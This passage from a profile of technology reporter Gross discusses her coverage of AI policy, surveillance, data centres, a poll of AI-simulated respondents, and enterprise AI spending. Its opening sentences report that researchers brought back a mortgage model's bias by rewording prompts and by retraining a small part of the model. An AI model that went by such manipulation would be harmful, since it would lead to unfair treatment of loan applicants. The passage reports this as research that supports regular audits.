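An ordinary applicant couldn't interfere with a model in this way, but Tripathy and Buckmann also brought the bias back by rewording prompts and by retraining a very small part of the model. A bank that checks a model once and then adapts it for its own use could miss the problem. In Gross's story, the Lehigh researchers also recommended regular audits, which looks like better advice than their one-line instruction. Tripathy and Buckmann tested fairly small models with downloadable weights, so their results don't show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would behave.

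### Surveillance and health data

Gross's surveillance stories cover tools that help police but also affect innocent people. According to Route Fifty's summary, her February 2025 Stateline story on facial recognition described how false arrests and privacy concerns were leading lawmakers, state by state, to limit police use of the technology. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and suggests possible matches. Officers may treat a suggestion as an identification and arrest someone who merely looks similar.

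Licence-plate readers can threaten privacy even when they work perfectly. In December 2024, Gross wrote for States Newsroom about the spread of "smart city" tools and the privacy and ethical concerns they raise. Her article opened with police in St. Helena, California, who had spent nearly a week looking for a suspect in the hit-and-run death of an 81-year-old woman. They found him after cameras made by the company Flock recorded his car near the scene. Such cameras also have to record every other car that passes, so drivers' privacy depends heavily on the rules for how long police keep the data and who can search it.

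Her August 2024 story on period-tracking apps, also for States Newsroom, is about data that people hand over voluntarily. It begins with Danielle Kelvas, a doctor who stopped using such an app after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and Tennessee banned the procedure. Kelvas said it frightened her how closely the app had tracked her. The fear is that a record of a missed period could become evidence in an investigation. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers doctors and insurers but generally not apps that people download themselves. This is one reason the state privacy laws in Gross's July 2024 survey matter to people with no particular interest in AI.

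She also covered the theft of personal data, including a hack of a school software provider. In another story, security experts told her that AI and stolen data on the dark web had made it easier than ever to be a scammer.

### Data centres

AI also affects people who never use it, through the data centres it runs on. According to Route Fifty's summary, Gross's April 2025 story for Stateline, *As demand for AI rises, so do power thirsty data centers*, describes residents and state legislators weighing financial benefits against energy and environmental problems. A county can collect tax from a new data centre while households elsewhere on the same grid help pay for the extra power supply, so the issue concerns states as well as the town where a company wants to build.

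She also reported that environmentalists were cautious about using AI in their own work because of the energy and water it requires.

### The poll that asked no people

On 28 August 2024, Gross published *Americans' perception of AI is generally negative, though they see 'beneficial applications'*. It reports a survey for Heartland Forward, an Arkansas think tank, covering nine states in the middle of the country. More than 75% of respondents felt sceptical, scared or otherwise negative about AI, and 83% thought it could harm their job opportunities or careers. At least 93% considered it at least moderately important for governments to regulate AI.

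These respondents were all simulated by AI. According to the methods note in Heartland Forward's *New poll shows uncertainty about AI's impact on the heartland*, the polling company, Aaru, built digital environments from recent news and social media and filled them with at least 500 "AI-generated respondents" per state, or at least 4,500 in all.

Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, explained how Aaru's election polls work. The company uses census data to create AI agents that resemble the voters in a district, and gives each one hundreds of personality traits. The agents read online material meant to match the media habits of the people they imitate, and Aaru then asks them questions. Albergotti said news coverage of the Heartland Forward poll had glossed over its unusual method.

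Early in the article, Gross gave a clue that the respondents weren't human when she described Aaru as an "AI-powered polling group that uses news and social media to generate respondents". But a reader could easily take this to mean that Aaru found people through social media, and she never said plainly that no humans had answered. She also wrote that respondents "feel anxious" and that "a vast majority of Americans feel negatively" about AI, which the survey could not establish. As far as the article shows, the only people Heartland Forward consulted were guests at dinners in Fargo and Nashville, who included investors, business owners and policymakers.

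The method also casts doubt on one finding Gross reported, that there was very little variation by gender, age or race. This could equally reflect broad agreement among Americans or a flaw in the simulation. Albergotti cited Harvard researchers who had found that ChatGPT often failed to predict how opinions differ across those groups.

Aaru came within 371 votes of the result in a New York Democratic primary in June 2024. In September it projected that Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points, but Trump won it by about 1.5. That was not a final forecast, and polls of real people can also be wrong. A simulated election can be checked against the actual result, but a simulated poll on attitudes to AI has to be compared with real people's answers.

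Surveys of real people also show widespread concern, though they ask different questions. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten US adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup said attitudes had been improving before this decline. Gross's story may therefore have been roughly right about the general mood, but its figures are predictions of what Americans would say.

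Gallup has since begun testing simulated responses itself. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter list accuracy, suitability, transparency and ethical use among the open questions. Reporters can easily solve the transparency problem by telling readers in a story's first paragraph that software answered the questions.

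## What does she report on at CIO Dive?

CIO Dive covers IT strategy, infrastructure, software, security and big data for people who run technology in large organisations. It belongs to Informa TechTarget, whose Industry Dive team also publishes 34 sister sites on fields from banking to waste. CIO Dive says its journalists serve 14 million decision-makers, but that figure is probably for the whole group.

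The newsletter is free, and CIO Dive doesn't say in its description of itself how it makes money. Free trade publications usually rely on advertising, much of it from companies that want to sell to their readers. If CIO Dive does too, its advertisers probably include the kind of technology companies that Gross covers.

CIO Dive is an industry publication, the kind of outlet where most AI coverage appeared when States Newsroom created Gross's previous job. A state legislator could subscribe to the newsletter for free, but the articles are written for people who manage AI budgets. They are also harder to reprint than her States Newsroom stories, because CIO Dive sends anyone who wants to reuse an article to a licensing form.

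### Her beat

Gross's title is enterprise AI reporter. "Enterprise" is the trade's word for a large company or other organisation. The 25 most recent articles that CIO Dive lists on her page run from 25 September to 5 November 2026, and only one has a headline about government policy. Four are about businesses that use AI: Yum Brands (the owner of KFC and Taco Bell), Heineken, Expedia and the Kraft Group. Others cover Microsoft, Google and Meta, which sell AI. Several are about whether companies are earning back what they spend on AI, including *Finance teams go all in on AI, in pursuit of ROI* (2 October). ROI is return on investment, what a company gains from a project compared with what it spent.

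The article on policy, *What does a midterm power shift mean for AI policy?*, is the closest of the 25 to her old beat. It was published on 4 November, the day after the congressional elections. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats had won control of Congress and that opposition to AI data centres had helped shape key races. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, had backed the AI industry but struggled to turn their money into victories.

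By the midterms, the complaints about data centres that Gross had covered for Stateline in 2025 were influencing who ran Congress. The result matters to her CIO Dive readers because it affects which rules their companies must follow. Democratic control probably makes Congress less likely to cancel state AI laws without replacing them, so companies that have put off preparing for the California and Colorado rules due in January 2027 now have less reason to wait.

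### Is the spending paying off?

Gross often reports on new research from advisory firms. She writes some of these articles as a "Dive Brief", which lists the main findings in a few bullet points and then adds context. The audio versions last three or four minutes. The short format helps explain how she publishes much more often than States Newsroom required.

In *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (2 September 2026), she reported on a survey by Gartner, an IT advisory firm. Between January and April, Gartner surveyed more than 1,300 leaders at organisations with over $50 million in revenue. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations had successfully extended AI across several business units (Gartner put the figure at 22% in its headline). Even so, 85% of technology leaders planned to spend more on AI the following year. About 11% of organisations did not know clearly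 how much they had spent on it in 2025.

Gross also reported that nearly three-quarters of senior business executives had successfully scaled fewer than 25% of their AI pilots, or small trials. Her headline uses a different measure. A company could abandon most of its pilots and still succeed with one large system used in every department, or it could turn many pilots into permanent tools that are each used in only one office.

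Gartner, which ran the survey, sells research and advice to technology leaders. Tina Nunno, a Gartner analyst, recommended "disciplined measurement tied directly to business outcomes", which is the kind of work clients pay Gartner to help with. The answers were also at least four months old when the firm released them. The sample is large, though, and a company that sold AI products would have had more reason to report success.

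Gross's *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (22 September 2026) covers a report by the consulting firm McKinsey on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with limited supervision. McKinsey found that most enterprises were exceeding their AI budgets as their use of agents grew. Only a quarter of companies said the tools had meaningfully sped up product development, and productivity fell at 30% of companies after teams started using them.

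The evidence for those percentages is unclear. Gross wrote that McKinsey had collected data from search queries, news articles, patents, research publications, investment and demand for talent. Such data can show that companies are interested in coding agents, but not whether a team became more productive. The percentages presumably come from a survey, but her summary doesn't give the number of companies that answered. "Productivity" could also mean lines of code, finished features or sales per employee, and an agent might raise one while lowering another.

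McKinsey has a commercial interest here too, since it advises companies on how to organise their work. Martin Harrysson, a senior partner, said companies needed to move towards "smaller, highly leveraged teams that supervise agents through execution". This may be good advice, but testing it would require comparing companies that had reorganised in this way with similar ones that had not, and the figures Gross reported don't include that comparison.

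On 5 November, Gross returned to spending in *As AI costs climb, knowing when to pull back becomes critical*.

### Whose risk, and who governs it?

In the Gartner article, the risk is that a company will lose money. Nunno warned that organisations without a clear view of their AI spending risked falling short on ROI and ending up with "wasted resources and unmet expectations". In Gross's States Newsroom stories, the people at risk were usually outside the organisation using the technology, such as mortgage applicants, older job seekers and innocent people whom police might arrest.

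"Governance" also changes meaning. In her 2024 survey of state laws, it involved legislatures, advisory councils and attorneys general, while in a business publication it usually means a company's control of its own systems. CIO Dive used it in that sense in 2025, before Gross arrived, when it reported on AI governance staff at 50 large banks. Evident Insights, an industry research firm, found that 41 of the banks employed such specialists at the end of 2024, up from 31 a year earlier. The number with an executive in charge of AI governance rose from 15 to 33.

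Gross wrote about this kind of control in *Banks prioritize responsible AI, governance as use soars* (6 October) and *Who actually controls enterprise AI?* (7 October). Her other headlines that month included *Agentic AI gap persists between executives, workers* (16 October) and *AI risks, value remain unaligned for CIOs* (19 October).

A bank's governance staff can protect the public as well as the bank. They are the obvious people to run the regular audits that the Lehigh researchers recommended after their mortgage experiment. They may also have to keep the records and arrange the human reviews that Colorado's new law requires. But the bank appoints them and decides what they may do. Rejected applicants have no right to their help unless a law or the bank's policy gives them one.

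The two kinds of risk also raise different questions when something goes wrong. Gross discusses the CIO's responsibility within the company in "The fall guy: CIOs get blamed for AI errors", an episode of *Tech News this Week* listed on TechTarget's *New & Notable* page. Krista Griffith, the Delaware legislator in Gross's 2024 survey, was concerned with how someone outside the company could appeal.

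A company can also meet its financial targets with a system that treats people unfairly. Hiring software may save a lot of staff time by quickly rejecting applications, and it saves just as much if it rejects older applicants because of their age. Gross covered an allegation of this kind in 2024, in the iTutorGroup case. Without a law against age discrimination, the rejected applicants would have borne all the harm, and the company would have had little financial reason to treat it as a risk.
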